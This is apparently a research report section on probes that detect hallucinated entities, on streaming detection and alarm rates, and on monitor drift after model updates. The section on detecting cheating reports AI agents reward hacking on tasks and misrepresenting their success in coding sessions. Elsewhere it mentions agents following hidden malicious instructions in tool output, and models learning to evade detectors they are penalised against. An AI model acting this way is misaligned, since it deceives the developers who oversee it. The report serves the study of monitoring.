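*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of token-level probes. It looks for invented entities, such as people, dates and citations, in answers several paragraphs long. A probe can score an entity as the model writes it because an entity has a clear beginning and end, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

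The researchers collected prompts about specialist topics, famous people, academic references and court cases, and asked for as many specific details as possible. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in each answer, search the web for them and label each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

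These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 mistakes into passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The basic detector is a linear probe on a layer near the end of the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because often only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be in the last two digits. The training therefore combines two penalties:

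loss = (1 − ω) × (errors on individual tokens) + ω × (errors on each entity's highest score)

The researchers raised ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learned from every token at first and then mainly from the most informative token in each entity.

A stronger version of the detector adds small adjustable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. These adapters can change what the model writes, so training included a penalty on such changes. The penalty kept Llama 3.1 8B's general performance close to the original, and the detector found invented entities with an AUROC of 0.89.

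The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the share of errors the LoRA version catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Errors caught by LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
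| Competition mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The probes had a large advantage on long answers, but training them on short trivia answers was not enough to produce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

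The mathematics result is surprising because the training data contained no mathematics. It was less impressive in Llama 3.1 8B, where the linear probe scored 0.845, slightly below semantic entropy at 0.852. The researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions had more chances to get a high score. If the model writes more when a problem is hard, length could explain part of the result. The test also checked only whether the final answer was wrong, not whether the probe had found the step where the model went wrong.

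These labels record whether the web supports an entity, not how the model produced it, so a lucky guess counts as supported. A true but obscure name may be labeled hallucinated because Claude could not find enough evidence, so the probe could learn to flag obscure names.

The LoRA probes also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their results on their own model's text. Like the observer probes, they must get much of their information from the text and their own model's stored knowledge of the subject.

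Obeso and colleagues tested a probe during generation by stopping Llama 3.3 70B and replacing its answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the difficult factual questions and got less than 30% of those attempts right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the probes were not reliable enough for production.

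### Faster warnings and longer reasoning

A later paper, *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), examines how quickly a detector can react. Its method calculates a risk score as the model writes, and in one example the score jumps near "Zurich" in the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich." On average, the score crossed its threshold 1.2 tokens after an error began, and stopping there would have avoided about 18 more tokens. The method detected 68.4% of the tokens in hallucinated entities, and 71.8% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated.

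Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the warning. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats this as a problem of change detection, which engineers already use to notice when a machine starts producing faulty parts. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ)

Here sₜ is positive if the evidence at token t is more typical of a hallucination than of sound text, and negative if it is less typical. The detector raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. If each token of an invented name adds 1.5 to W and the threshold is 4, the alarm comes at the third token. With a threshold of 2, it would come at the second token, but ordinary fluctuations would cause more false alarms.

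In a chain of thought, a step can be sound on its own and still depend on an earlier mistake. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses two scores, one for whether the current step introduces an error and one for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Adding 7 correctly to an invented total would score low on the first and high on the second. The second score matters more for improvised answers, because an early guess can affect every step after it.

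Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting AI models, has also trained probes to find factual claims in long answers and classify them as true or false. Other probes classify the model's corrections and retractions as successful or unsuccessful. With these probes, a system could revise a flagged claim instead of abandoning the whole answer.

### Detecting cheating

A model can also get a result by reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a fault in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of tasks for AI agents.

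Goodfire's researchers used simple, artificial code examples to look for an internal signal of cheating. They used the same method as Cox and colleagues, a difference of averages, to find a direction associated with reward hacking. They then searched ordinary web text for passages that activated it strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image program that hid information it would need later.

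These passages support the view that the direction represents the general idea of cheating. They also raise a problem for a monitor, because an agent that finds a loophole and reports it might activate the same direction as one that exploits it.

According to Goodfire, its probes catch cases that language models miss when they check the chain of thought, and work well beyond their training data. It also says they use little enough compute for real-time monitoring. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these conclusions, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

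Detectors that use no activations can also find cheating. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network on records of what agents did in a computer terminal. The network caught 83% of reward hacking with a 5% false-alarm rate, at roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model given the same information, which caught 71%. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, probes on a model with half a billion parameters found its cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of its output, such as matching text. The model had learned only obvious tricks, so the comparison does not show how well either method would detect subtle ones.

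Cheating is different from guessing. A model may guess a birthplace without exploiting anything, or it may carefully work out how to tamper with a grading program. Cheating and guessing overlap when a model presents an answer it found in an answer key as the result of its own calculation.

Goodfire also counts copying a solution from memory as reward hacking if the model was told to solve the problem itself. By this report's definitions, that answer is recalled. A detector that could distinguish it from a solution the model worked out would identify the answer's origin, even when both solutions are correct.

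### How often a flag is right

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how common improvised answers are. Suppose 1% of answers are improvised, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 answers, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 improvised ones and wrongly flags 495 of the remaining 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The general formula is:

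share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of answers that are improvised, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With d and f unchanged, the result varies widely:

| Improvised answers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 60% | 96% |

The share of answers that are improvised depends on what people ask. When Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about people's relatives and birth dates, about 60% of its answers were errors with little connection to the person. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Misrepresenting success is a different fault from guessing, but the figure shows how rare a serious fault can be in ordinary use. A detector tested on equal numbers of sound and improvised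 answers will therefore look much better than it would where improvised answers are that rare.

Long answers make false alarms worse because the detector has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. At the 10% rate in the table of results for invented entities, an accurate answer with twenty names and dates would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per entity. Errors within one answer are probably correlated, which would make the chance of at least one false alarm somewhat lower.

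A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao had wanted at least 40 cases and considers the evidence insufficient, but catching none is still a serious warning. In the same experiment, thresholds chosen for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19–20% for the main monitors.

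A slower, more accurate checker can make the flags more reliable by examining only the answers that the probe flags. Alfano and colleagues note that developers often combine probes with a language model in this way. In the example with 1% improvised answers, suppose the second checker also has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. The gain would be smaller if both checkers tend to flag the same obscure names.

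The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on how the system responds to a flag. If it refuses to answer, each false alarm deprives the user of a sound answer. If it looks up a name or runs a sum through a calculator, a false alarm only adds some time and computation. Asking the model to try again also takes little extra computation, but when Sun and colleagues did this, Gemma corrected only about 12% of its flagged addition errors. A separate tool seems more promising for arithmetic, as long as the model reports the tool's result.

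### When the model changes

A detector may stop working properly when the developer updates the model, even if it still ranks answers well. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds.

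The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. However, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts may now exceed the old threshold.

With an increase of that size, most flags from a detector of rare faults would be false alarms. If 1% of answers were improvised and the detector caught 90% of them, a false-alarm rate of 15.12% would mean that fewer than 6% of flagged answers were improvised.

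Choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in the nine comparisons where the researchers tested this repair. The repair should also work for a detector of improvised answers, but the developer would need answers known not to be improvised. These are harder to collect than harmless prompts, because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. They would also have to come from the updated model, which may now guess where the old one recalled a fact. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent examples to set a threshold with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

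Developers can also make a detector less reliable by training the model against it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising flagged behaviour may teach the model to do the same thing in ways the detector misses.

### Building a record into the model

Instead of inferring an answer's origin from activations, a developer could design a model that records it. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tried this with two small networks that solve an arithmetic problem. Every answer y has to pass through two intermediate numbers, z₂ and z₃:

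z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

y = z₃ mod 8

In one problem where d, one of the inputs, is 1, the network normally has z₂ = 4, which gives z₃ = 5 and an answer of 5. If Belay replaces z₂ with 12, z₃ becomes 13 but the answer is still 5, so the two runs can't be told apart by their answers.

Belay's system records the value of z₂ and uses it to make certain words, such as "Here" instead of "Now", slightly more likely in a short report about the calculation. A detector given the word preferences can recover z₂ from the wording alone. It succeeded on all 128 pairs of runs in each of two tests, for both kinds of network.

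The method works because these networks have no other route to the answer. Belay also trained networks to give only the final answer, without requiring particular intermediate numbers. These networks solved the problem perfectly, but Belay examined one of them with linear probes and found no suitable intermediate number. A large language model has many parallel routes to an answer, as Claude does when it adds numbers, so finding the right quantity to record would be much harder.

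### Live use so far

No developer appears to have publicly reported using a detector of guessed answers on live conversations. The closest reported use is detecting misuse. Google's research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) informed the misuse probes that the company deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, as Shire and Kim note. That research focused on user inputs and did not test whether a probe could flag a response partway through. It also found that probes still have difficulty when live inputs differ from their training data.
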